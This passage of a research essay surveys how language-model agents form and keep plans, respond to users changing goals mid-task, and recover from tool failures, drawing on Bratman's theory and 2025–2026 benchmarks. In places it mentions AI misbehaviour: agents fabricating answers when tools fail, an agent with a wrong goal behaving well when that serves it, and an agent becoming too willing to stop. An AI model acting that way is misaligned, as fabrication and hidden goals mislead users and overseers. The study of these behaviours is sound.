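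Intentions do this by shaping later reasoning. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and has also arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. The intention to fly poses the problem of how to get to the airport. The arrangement with his friend rules out one solution, the afternoon limousine, before he has compared its price or comfort with anything else. He only needs to weigh the remaining options, a taxi and a bus. The first two signs above roughly correspond to these roles, since an agent that anticipates lets a later step rule out options at an earlier one, and an agent that revises selectively treats the rest of its plan as settled.

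Intentions also have to resist reconsideration most of the time to be useful, and Bratman makes this resistance part of the definition of an intention. Suppose you have decided to see a play instead of a piano concert, and on arriving you find that the tickets cost more than you expected. You might choose the concert if you reconsidered, but the time and effort of reconsidering may outweigh what you would gain by switching. It is then reasonable to see the play, even though you would reasonably have chosen something else if you had been deciding from scratch.

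Bratman contrasts this view with one suggested by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs. On Davidson's view, an intention has no hold on the agent beyond the reasons that supported it, so there is no presumption in favour of keeping it when those reasons change. A recomputing planner behaves as Davidson describes, because each plan is its current judgement of what to do and lasts only until it computes the next one.

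The difference is clearest when the reasons are evenly balanced. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French, and who sees no common scale for comparing the two. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight, each time acting on something he values. An observer who judged each decision separately would find nothing wrong, but no continuing plan connects them. A commitment test therefore has to compare agents with different histories, rather than only score the quality of each action.

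An agent can also keep a plan at one level while changing it at another. Bratman describes a student who keeps to a plan of earning a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Likewise, an agent that changes the order of translation and classification may have kept its plan to put a review summary in the report. An experimenter who finds no commitment to the order has shown only that the agent had no plan at that level of detail. Bratman expects plans to be partial, with details filled in as the time for action approaches, so the lack of a fixed detail is weak evidence that the agent had no plan at all.

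Not all philosophers accept that intentions carry special rational demands of this kind, and *Minimalism about Intentions* argues that such demands are largely unnecessary. This disagreement is about what a rational agent ought to do, so the commitment test can still show what an agent does. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat failing the test as a defect.

### Bold and cautious agents

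*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned Bratman's account into a design for machines. The design stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately and organises the intentions into plans. When a new option comes up, a filter checks whether it is compatible with the existing plans. The agent deliberates about compatible options and ignores incompatible ones, unless they meet a condition in a second mechanism, the override, which identifies problems and opportunities important enough to reopen a plan.

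An override that is too sensitive makes the agent reopen its plans so often that they no longer save any deliberation, while one that is not sensitive enough lets the agent carry on when it ought to react. An agent sometimes ignores an option it would have accepted had it considered it, and an observer may be able to detect this even though the agent never does. An experimenter could test a language model for this by making the unused route slightly better than the one the agent has begun, then increasing the advantage until the agent switches. If agents with no history choose the better route at a much smaller advantage, the difference measures how strongly the agent's history keeps it on its route.

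How much commitment is useful depends on the environment. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which seldom reconsidered a plan before finishing it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered often. They tested both in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent carries tiles to holes while objects appear and disappear. Their results supported commitment as a strategy. Pollack repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a more complicated grid where agents also had to manage fuel and choose among several kinds of goal.

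Pollack used 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered its options until it had finished its current plan, and the least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed. More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed was small at low rates of change, largest at middling rates, and smaller again at high rates, though never negative. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings.

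Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few distractions and plenty of time to think about them. As the world speeds up, there are more options to consider and less time to respond, so ignoring most of them helps more. At very high speeds, both agents fail at most tasks, and the committed agent loses more by ignoring opportunities. At the extremes of the commitment scale, making an agent more committed brought no further improvement, and making it less committed did no further harm.

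These findings add a second reason not to expect strong commitment from language-model agents, besides the fact that replanning takes them little compute. The world in Tileworld changes while the agent deliberates, whereas the files in the twelve-step report stay the same however long the model takes over its next action. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, by Cariani, doubts that constantly deliberating from scratch would be feasible for an agent in open-ended work such as finishing a script. It might be feasible in a short office task with a cheap model. An agent that fails the commitment test in such a task may plan well but have no need to keep its plans. Passing the test is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent maintains a plan than failing it is evidence that the agent does not.

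A designer could also make an agent far more stubborn than a reasonable person. Bratman discusses Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink an unpleasant but non-lethal toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives before the drink is due, so by the afternoon there is no reason left to drink it. Edward McClennen argued that a rational person would form the intention and then carry it out, because people who follow this policy get the money. Bratman disagrees about people who reflect on their reasons, but allows that a policy like McClennen's might suit an artificial planner, whose designer only needs the policy to work well in the long run. An agent that keeps to its route when switching would obviously be better may therefore be holding a plan too firmly, and its poor performance wouldn't show that it had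 no plan.

### What can a language model maintain?

A language-model agent, unlike the planners Bratman and Pollack had in mind, has no built-in store for its intentions, and its model may not be running between actions.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the harness in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, resends the whole history to the model after every tool call, with the new result at the end. Each request is stateless, meaning that the server doesn't need to remember the previous one. The model can write or revise a list of steps with the update_plan tool, and the list then becomes part of the history like any other tool call.

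The server does usually keep something between requests, but only to save computation. As the model processes each token, it computes internal values called keys and values, which it consults when processing later tokens. Keeping these in a cache avoids computing them again. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model whose computation is deterministic, the cached values at position i depend only on the tokens up to that position:

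KVᵢ = F(t₁, …, tᵢ)

Here t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens and F is a function that the model's weights determine. The cache therefore contains no information that isn't already in the text. If the server deletes the cache and the harness sends the same history again, the model recomputes the same values and can continue as before.

A plan doesn't have to be readable in the text, though. A model might form a representation of later steps while processing the user's instructions. The values at those positions stay the same as the history grows, so the model can use them many steps later. The agent behaves the same whether the server stores these values or recomputes them. But if the harness cuts that part of the history, the representation is lost, and the agent has to rebuild the plan from the remaining history or from its files.

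The equation also limits what an agent can commit to in private. Chance enters when the system picks each output token from the probabilities that the model assigns, so an agent can't choose at random between two equal routes, leave the choice unwritten and act on it ten steps later. Once it has taken the first step on one route, or mentioned the route in its reasoning, the record contains the choice. If two runs have identical contexts, the model gives the same probabilities for the next action in both, whatever happened earlier. Any commitment effect in an ordinary loop must therefore come from the record, so the commitment test must keep the files the same while leaving the agents with different records.

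Such an agent keeps no plan in private memory between calls, but it can still maintain one in the sense that an earlier plan, written or internal, affects later actions in ways that the present state of the task doesn't explain. A recomputing planner uses the record to find out what the files contain and what the user wants, while an agent with a maintained plan also uses it, in effect, to continue what it was doing.

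An outside experimenter who finds no plan in the visible log can't conclude that the agent had no written plan, because the user can't read all of the model's reasoning in some current systems. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to the server in encrypted form, and that reasoning may include a fully written plan. When the history becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that includes another encrypted item, which Bolin says "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation.

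Systems that edit the cache directly are another exception. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the cached values for old material while keeping those for later material. Suppose the model reads passages A, B and C in that order, and the system then drops A. The values for C still reflect A, because the model computed them while A was available. If the system had dropped A before the model read C, the text and the remaining positions would be the same, but the values for C would be different. An old plan's influence could therefore outlast the model's access to the passage that produced it. The method may well spread, since dropping old tool results this way cut costs by an average of 27.7% compared with summarising the history, and raised average scores by 1.7 points.

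There is good evidence that a model can settle on an action within a single call before its text reveals the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted models at different points in their reasoning and measured which action they would choose if they had to answer immediately. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, after six changes on average. In the 753 decisions where the text contained an identifiable commitment to an action, the preference had settled before that commitment 99.87% of the time, by a median of 523 tokens. The experiment measured the choice of only one action, so it doesn't show that the models represented a sequence of later ones.

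### Is behaviour enough?

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes scoring agents on five criteria using only their trajectories, whatever their internal design. For the criterion that covers planning, an experimenter would insert different kinds of error into tool results and check whether the agent's response fits each kind. An agent behaves as if it has a model of what its actions do when it identifies the type of error and changes its strategy, but not when it repeats the failed call. The paper describes the method and leaves the benchmark itself to later work.

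Upreti and colleagues relate this question to an old dispute about what a machine's behaviour can show. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its conversation, while John Searle argued that a system could manipulate symbols successfully without understanding them. Upreti and colleagues make no claim about understanding, and they accept that an agent's output may not show how the agent organised its work.

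Bratman's account of intention offers a good argument for a behavioural approach. If an intention is whatever plays a certain role in settling questions, ruling out options and resisting reconsideration, then an agent with something that plays this role has intentions, however its network is built. Cariani makes the related point that, for design, it matters little whether intentions can be reduced to beliefs and desires, so long as they have a distinct function. But much of the role Bratman describes lies in the agent's reasoning, and different reasoning can lead to the same action. An agent that doesn't take a tempting option may have a plan that rules it out, or may not have noticed it.

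Changing strategy after an error is also weaker evidence than Upreti and colleagues' description suggests. A stepwise policy could have learned to correct the command after one kind of error message and switch tools after another. Any language model can be described as a function from its context to its next output, so for any finite set of behavioural tests, some stepwise policy would pass them all. The tests can still make that explanation implausible, because the policy would need a suitable response to every combination of task and perturbation. If the combinations are numerous and unlike anything in its training, it is more reasonable to suppose that the agent is working out the consequences of its actions.

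Arghal and colleagues argue that evidence from inside the network is necessary. An agent pursuing the right goal may fail a behavioural test because it lacks some skill, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves its purposes. They acknowledge a theoretical result that an observer who can design an agent's environments could in principle identify its goal from behaviour. The result requires, among other things, that the agent sees everything relevant and acts optimally, and they think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. Their study combined the maze tests with probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal values. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the probes recovered plans several steps long. After it had reasoned, the internal values were more sharply focused on the next action.

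The maze experiments can't show whether the agent kept a plan from one move to the next. Arghal and colleagues deliberately let it see the whole grid at every turn, so it didn't need memory. An agent that made a new plan before each move would also have a plan of several steps at that point. Finding a plan inside the network distinguishes a planner from a policy that chooses one step at a time, but to show that the plan persisted, an experimenter also has to show that the earlier plan influenced the later one.

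Internal measurements alone can also mislead, because the effect of shared text can be mistaken for a shared plan. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) interrupted a task partway through with either an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy or neutral filler text of the same length. At the next step, the average similarity between the agent's internal states was 0.922 with no addition, 0.979 with the filler and 0.995 with the instruction. The filler produced most of the increase seen with the instruction, but it did not produce the pattern of behaviour that went with commitment.

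The evidence required depends on the claim. Well-controlled tests of anticipation are probably enough to show that an agent takes later steps into account, so experimenters don't need to examine the network's internals for that. A commitment effect supports the further claim that something in the agent's history is keeping it on its route. To show that this is an internal plan rather than a habit of continuing whatever the record contains, an experimenter would have to find the plan's representation, change it, and see whether the agent's later steps change to match.

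## What happens when the goal changes partway through?

When a user changes the goal partway through a task, AI agents usually respond to the new request but often fail to update the rest of their work to match. The evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 in which researchers sent new messages between steps, not while the agents were reasoning. Most scored only the final result, so there is much better evidence about how often agents fail after a change than about what happens to their plans.

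### Additions, revisions and retractions

A user can edit a goal by adding a requirement (an addition), replacing one with another (a revision), or withdrawing one (a retraction). Suppose the agent preparing the twelve-step report has just translated the customer reviews (B3). The user might ask for an extra chart, switch the currency from dollars to euros, or withdraw an earlier instruction to use only reviews from verified buyers.

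When the goal changes, how much finished work stays usable depends on how much the agent has built on the changed requirement. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an agent that has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user also wants it to check reviews, all three results are still usable. If the user no longer needs a fancy hotel, the agent has to drop the rating filter and rank a longer list. If the user would rather be near the airport, the location filter is wrong, and so is the list that the rating filter produced from it.

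The airport case is easy to get wrong because the rating requirement itself hasn't changed. Chowdhury proves that a fixed rule can't always give correct results with the least possible work if it is based only on whether each finished step's own requirement changed. Such a rule treats the rating filter the same way whether or not the list it worked from is still valid, so keeping the result will sometimes be wrong and redoing the step will sometimes be unnecessary. To do better, the agent has to know which earlier results each step used.

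Retraction is the hardest edit to score. When the user withdraws the verified-buyers rule, the agent has to go back for the reviews it discarded at B2. It also has to recheck any conclusions it drew from the smaller set, such as that customers rarely complain about delivery, even if they don't mention verified buyers. A grader can check a revision by looking for the new value, such as a total in euros, but a retraction has no new value to look for. An agent that ignores the retraction may still produce a correct report if the withdrawn rule happened to make no difference.

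### Interrupting agents on the web

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested all three edits on agents that use websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, which has working copies of sites such as an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request so that it left out a detail, got one wrong or added a restriction. A later message from the user restored the original request, so the original answer key still applied.

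The agent first worked through the altered request to the end. The experimenters counted its actions and replayed the run up to a chosen point, normally 60% of the way through. They then inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they scored the uninterrupted run, in which the agent never received that message, against the final goal.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved after the message, with the share it solved without the message in brackets.

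| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Each model did about equally well on the three edits, but success after a retraction is weaker evidence than success after the other two that the agent took the change into account. Opus solved 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without being told that the user had withdrawn a restriction. In those tasks, either the restriction didn't affect the answer or Opus had ignored it from the start. When told about the retraction, Opus solved 85 tasks, including 44 of those 50. Zou and colleagues required every message to be essential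 and checked the messages by hand, so retractions that matter seem to be hard to write.

The effect of timing is less clear. Opus solved 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet's success rate fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models can repair their earlier work, while smaller ones are hindered by it. However, the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four positions, and those for Qwen3 and Mistral are identical at the last one. At least some of these figures must be wrong, which leaves little support for a general rule about model size.

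Interruptions probably made the runs longer, although the reported action counts mostly changed little or fell. After an addition, each model's average changed by less than one action. After a revision, the change ranged from about four fewer actions to one more, and after a retraction all six models took between two and eight fewer. These decreases may come from how the actions were counted. Opus averaged 16.3 actions on the uninterrupted revision tasks and 12.0 on the interrupted ones. Replaying 60% of the uninterrupted run would take about ten actions, leaving only two after the message, but Opus was still completing tasks ten or more actions after it. The 12.0 figure therefore probably excludes the replayed actions, and including them would make the interrupted runs longer than the uninterrupted ones.

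An agent can accept a change to its task without fully acting on it. In one map task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent accepted the new starting point but left the old one in the route form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it updated the form and recalculated both routes before answering.

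InterruptBench's measures don't show whether an agent made a new plan or adjusted its old one. An agent that finishes in a few actions might have kept its old plan or made a new one for the little work that remained. The benchmark also doesn't test whether agents think several steps ahead. In the map example, the agent had to change the form before it could calculate the right times, so the correction doesn't show that it was planning beyond the next step.

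### Requirements that must be forgotten

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentFlux, a benchmark in which a simulated user states some plausible requirements and later withdraws them. The researchers kept one of these decoys only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. The user also replaces some details, for example by naming one programming language and later switching to another.

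The main test had 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, describing tables, summarising documents and calling tools. For each requirement, the user could state at most one decoy and one replaced value in the easy condition, and up to five of each in the hard condition. At the end, the user asked for the answer without repeating the final requirements. In a larger trial of 627 tasks, hard conversations averaged 37 turns and 2.5 decoys.

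The table shows the share of tasks on which each model earned full marks. In the first column, the model received the final task in a single message.

| Model | Given directly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
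| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

All eight models lost more than half of their full-mark answers in the hard condition. The first column makes the models look weaker than they were, because 42 of the tasks ask for table descriptions or summaries, on which full marks are almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of them. On the other 83 tasks, it got full marks on 79 when it received the task directly and on 33 in the hard condition.

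Conversation length alone explains little of the overall loss. To test its effect, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the final task in the first message, followed by as many further messages as in the changing conversations, each confirming that nothing had changed. The model's mean score, which includes partial marks, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when it received the task in a single message and 0.469 when the requirements changed. In mathematics, however, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations whether or not anything changed. The researchers attribute this to the model settling on an answer too early.

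The results don't show how often agents kept obeying requirements the user had withdrawn, or how much of the losses this caused, if any. Obeying a decoy changes an agent's grade, but agents can also lose marks for other reasons. The number of decoys rose with the number of replaced values, so their effects on the scores can't be separated. When the researchers read conversations in which the user had deleted a requirement, the agents had often correctly left it out of the answer. In the tool-calling tasks, agents commonly used the new value after a replacement but put it in the wrong field.

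IntentFlux can't distinguish repair from replanning and offers no evidence about anticipation, because its main test scores a final answer and doesn't compare the agent's work before and after each edit.

### Knowing the goal is not enough

An agent could fail because it has lost track of the user's current requirements, or because it can't meet them even when it has tracked them correctly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues separated these causes with StateForge, a program that maintains a list of current requirements. After each message, a language model updates the list, removing withdrawn requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. StateForge then places the list just before the user's latest message.

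StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. When the researchers replaced the tracker's list with the true final goal, the score rose to 0.549. The model scored 0.778 when it received the task directly, so even a perfect account of the goal recovered only about 44% of the loss.

StateForge may help simply by reminding the agent what the user wants. In a second comparison, a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain, because the paper gives two scores for Qwen3.5-122B at medium difficulty without StateForge, 0.367 and 0.240. But the agent scored clearly higher with the true goal than with StateForge in the second comparison too.

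The old conversation was still in the context when the agent received the true goal, which may explain why so much of the loss remained. An experiment by Chowdhury supports this explanation. After a change of goal, GPT-5 passed 11% of tasks when it kept both its finished work and its full message history, the same as when it started over. It passed 52% when it kept the work but a short summary of what was done and what was left to do replaced the history.

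*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports similar findings from tests in which users revealed details gradually, revised them or switched to a related task. When users switched tasks while asking for database queries, GPT 5.5's accuracy was 65%, compared with 80% when it received the final task directly. Restating the complete current goal at every turn raised accuracy to 75%.

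Restating the goal can sometimes prevent the drop in performance, though. Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-122B on 100 tasks with live tools, such as ordering deliveries. Its partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the goal changed, but the loss disappeared when the user repeated the final goal at the end. Benchmarks in which the user restates the goal at the end may therefore miss the problem.

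A few revisions hurt performance much less than IntentFlux's hard conversations do. In Tack and colleagues' tests, two revisions reduced GPT 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 97% in mathematics and from 80% to 77% on database queries. Two switches to a different task reduced accuracy to 87.5% and 65%, respectively. GPT 5.1 correctly stated the user's current goal in 96% of mathematics conversations after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Tack and colleagues didn't test retractions. Their scores depend on the final answer, so they can't show whether a model reworked its plan or changed an earlier step in anticipation.

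### Results from newer models

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash on 181 web tasks. Users added requirements, replaced them, or replaced them only if some condition held, such as a large difference in price. No user simply withdrew a requirement, so retraction remains untested on these models.

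DynaRev also times the user's message differently from InterruptBench, sending it when the agent reaches a milestone that any successful run has to pass, such as seeing the first search results. On the median task, the earliest and latest agents reached the first milestone 36 percentage points apart, measured as a percentage of the length of each agent's run on the initial request. Interrupting every agent at 60%, as most of the InterruptBench tests do, can therefore catch them at quite different stages of the work.

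The models met every requirement on 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of tasks, with Opus 5.5 at 37%. Much of this difficulty comes from the tasks themselves. The researchers tested 30 tasks both with all the requirements given at the start and with some added along the way. Adding requirements later raised the score in 32% of model-task pairs, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. Additions don't consistently lower the newer models' scores, though they usually require extra actions.

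A language-model judge also found an appropriate response in the agents' first few actions after each message 67 to 69% of the time. But even after an appropriate first response, the agents satisfied only 59 to 72% of the requirements in that message, depending on the model. One agent correctly concluded that a cheaper option had become acceptable but then chose the more expensive one.

Programming agents similarly can often handle the user's latest request but fail to deliver everything the user asked for. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. When a stage of the work failed its checks, however, they got it fully right within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Even when they fixed an individual fault, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. The measures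 cover only the finished program, so they can't distinguish repair from replanning.

### Did the agents patch their plans or rework them?

Two older measures give more detail about how agents behave after a change. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents for banks, airlines and shops. The user makes successive requests, such as checking transactions and then disputing one, so the agent doesn't usually have to undo finished work. The main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

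The first measure, recovery time, separately counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new request, uses a relevant tool and achieves the new goal. If the request comes at turn 10 and the agent does these things at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5. The headline recovery rate is much less strict, because it counts a change as a recovery if the agent acknowledges the request and doesn't transfer the user to a human, even if it never completes the task. GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes on the new airline tasks by this standard, although its overall score on those tasks was 59.5%.

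The second measure is the share of redundant tool calls. A call is redundant if it exactly repeats one from the last three turns, or if the agent has already called the same function twice in a batch. For GPT-4o, the share was 89% on the new shop tasks and 14% on the new airline tasks. Redundant calls could mean that an agent has started again, but this measure would miss work repeated from ten turns earlier and might count calls as redundant when an agent looks up three different orders. Neither measure shows whether an agent reworked its plan or patched it.

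Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took a more direct approach, controlling what DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept available each time the user revised the goal.

| What happened at each revision | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continued as before | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Agent received one rewritten set of instructions | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Agent lost its message history | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| Agent lost its history and the browser went back to the start | 0.586 | 59.7 |

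Without its history, the agent took about three more actions and scored almost the same. Any plan from earlier steps would have been in that history, so the agent could apparently work out what to do from its instructions and the open web page about as well as it could with its old plan, as a recomputing planner would. This doesn't prove that the agent had no plan, because wiping the history also removed outdated material, and the benefit may have offset the harm of losing a useful plan.

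Returning the browser to the start did more damage, so the useful progress seems to have been mainly on the web page. In *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), however, where goals changed over seven turns, starting over beat continuing in 21 of 30 combinations of model, harness and type of task. The DynaRev agents had to fit all their work into 100 actions, which probably made starting over a bigger disadvantage for them.

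GitHarness saves a version of the work after each turn. When the user changes the goal, it returns to the most suitable version and has the agent change only what is necessary. GitHarness did better than having the agent continue from its current work in all 30 combinations. For example, with DeepSeek V4 Flash in the OpenHands harness, accuracy on search tasks was 27% when the agent continued, 39% when it started over and 57% with GitHarness. Selective reuse helps, but because GitHarness arranges it, the result doesn't show that agents would repair their plans on their own. Yang and colleagues also score the final task rather than how much of the earlier work is kept.

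Chowdhury's measure does distinguish repair from starting over. It labels each finished result as one to keep, patch or discard, and compares the work those choices require with the least work a correct set of choices would require. On travel-planning tasks, GPT-4o achieved 44% of the possible savings when it judged each result separately. It achieved 90% when it only had to identify the kind of change the user had made and an ordinary program worked out the consequences. GPT-4o could usually recognise the change but was much worse at tracing its effects through the plan. In both cases the experimenter supplied the plan, so these results don't show how agents revise their own plans.

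None of these studies shows an agent altering an earlier step because of a requirement that applies only to a later one. DynaRev comes closest by checking the first few actions, but its judge accepts any suitable response to the message, whether or not the agent was preparing for a later step. InterruptBench's replay method could test for such preparation if the inserted message affected only the end of the task, as the request for a report in French does.

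## What happens when tools fail or the environment's state is corrupted?

AI agents usually recover from a tool failure when they get an error message and retrying is enough. They do much worse when they have to find another way to do the work, and worse still when a tool returns wrong data that looks valid. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured these differences by breaking tools partway through tasks. Because a broken tool doesn't change the user's request, the experimenter can work out in advance which ways of completing it remain.

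### Four kinds of failure

Most of the experiments distinguish explicit failures, which produce a signal such as an error code, from silent failures, which produce output that looks valid but is wrong. They also distinguish temporary failures, which soon clear up, from permanent ones, which last for the rest of the task. The table shows how an agent should respond if the translation service fails at step B3 of the twelve-step report.

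| | Passing | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The service reports that it is overloaded. The agent should try again. | The service reports that it has closed down. The agent should use another service or, if there is none, stop and tell the user. |
| Silent | The service once returns reviews of a different product. The agent should notice and ask again. | The service returns the wrong reviews every time. The agent should notice, then use another service or stop. |

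An error message often indicates whether a retry could work, but wrong data rarely does, so the agent may have to repeat the request to find out. Retrying can also do harm. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed. If the connection drops while the agent is sending a report to a manager, the manager may already have it, and a retry would send a second copy.

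A failure can be permanent or temporary depending on what the agent is allowed to do about it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required locked files. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 10% of runs when it couldn't unlock the files and in 82% when it could. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 0% to 4%.

### How ToolMaze works

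*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking the weather, converting currencies and booking flights. Each task is a graph in which the nodes are tool calls and the links show which calls use the results of others. The benchmark has 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity.

| Level | Alternatives | Valid routes per task | Average tool calls |
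|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | None | 1 | 5.3 |
| Substitute | Another tool, or a few simpler ones, can replace one tool | 2 | 5.8 |
| Separate routes | Two series of tools, with none in common, can do the same part of the task | 2 | 6.7 |
| Mixed | Several such choices in one task | 6 | 11.0 |

The researchers build the graph and list every valid route through it before a language model turns the graph into a user's request. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request, and the researchers keep the task only if the two graphs match.

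Each task runs once undisturbed and once with each of the four kinds of failure, making 2,000 cases. The fault targets a chosen step. If that step has alternatives, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. Every model receives the same false response in the same case.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) instead injected faults at random, so the agents met different faults at different points. One agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and another, which also wrote reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, the difference could easily be due to chance.

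The silent faults in ToolMaze are meant to be easy to spot. A tool might return a negative price, Tokyo's weather for a query about Beijing, or a count of ten items above a list of two. Like those in most of these experiments, ToolMaze's silent faults corrupt only what the agent sees and leave the underlying state correct.

### Recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze's recovery rate leaves out runs in which the agent never reached the broken tool:

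recovery rate = runs in which the agent recovered / runs in which it met the fault

An agent recovers by retrying after a temporary failure, taking another valid route, or stopping when no route exists. The benchmark measures recovery separately from task success, because an agent can deal with the fault and then fail at a later step. It applies the rule on stopping strictly. In one example, an agent recognised that its data was corrupted but still called a later tool, which counted as a failure.

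The recovery cost measures wasted calls. For a single run that met the fault, it is

cost = 1 − s × c\* / max(c, c\*)

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response onwards, c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that succeeds with five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2. Any failed run has a cost of 1, however many calls it contained.

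A high average cost may therefore be a poor measure of wasted effort. Failed runs account for most of the cost, though Zhu and colleagues cite its rise as evidence that complex tasks trap agents in trial and error. For example, when its prompt warned about faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 35 of the 100 separate-route tasks after a permanent explicit failure. Its average cost was 67%, and the 65 failed runs contributed 65 of those percentage points. The successful runs averaged only about 6%, so when Claude found the other route, it took it almost directly.

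### What ToolMaze found

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts, an ordinary one and one that warned of possible failures. The warning told agents to check whether results made sense, mentioned that different tools might do the same job, and told them to stop if no approach would work. The table gives the average recovery rates with the warning.

| | Passing | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
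| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Agents recovered less often from silent failures than from explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for temporary faults and 21 points for permanent ones, an average of 37. It was smaller for permanent faults because agents seldom recovered from those even when the failure was explicit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show how much the warning can matter. The model completed 77% of undisturbed tasks, and the table gives its success rate after each kind of failure.

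| Failure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, passing | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, passing | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Average | 21.9% | 42.0% |

With the warning, Claude did almost as well after a temporary error as when nothing went wrong. It could evidently recover from these errors but often didn't unless the prompt warned that they might occur. The warning also helped with silent failures, but Claude still failed most of those tasks, even though the false data was meant to be obvious.

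A warning can also push an agent towards the wrong response. In chain tasks, where the right response to a permanent explicit failure was to stop, the warning raised GPT-5.5's recovery rate from about 19% to 86%. In separate-route tasks, where the agent had to find another way, the rate fell from 11% to 5%, probably because GPT-5.5 became too willing to stop. Claude improved on both, from 14% to 26% in chain tasks and from 23% to 35% in separate-route tasks.

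### Does recovery improve with model size?

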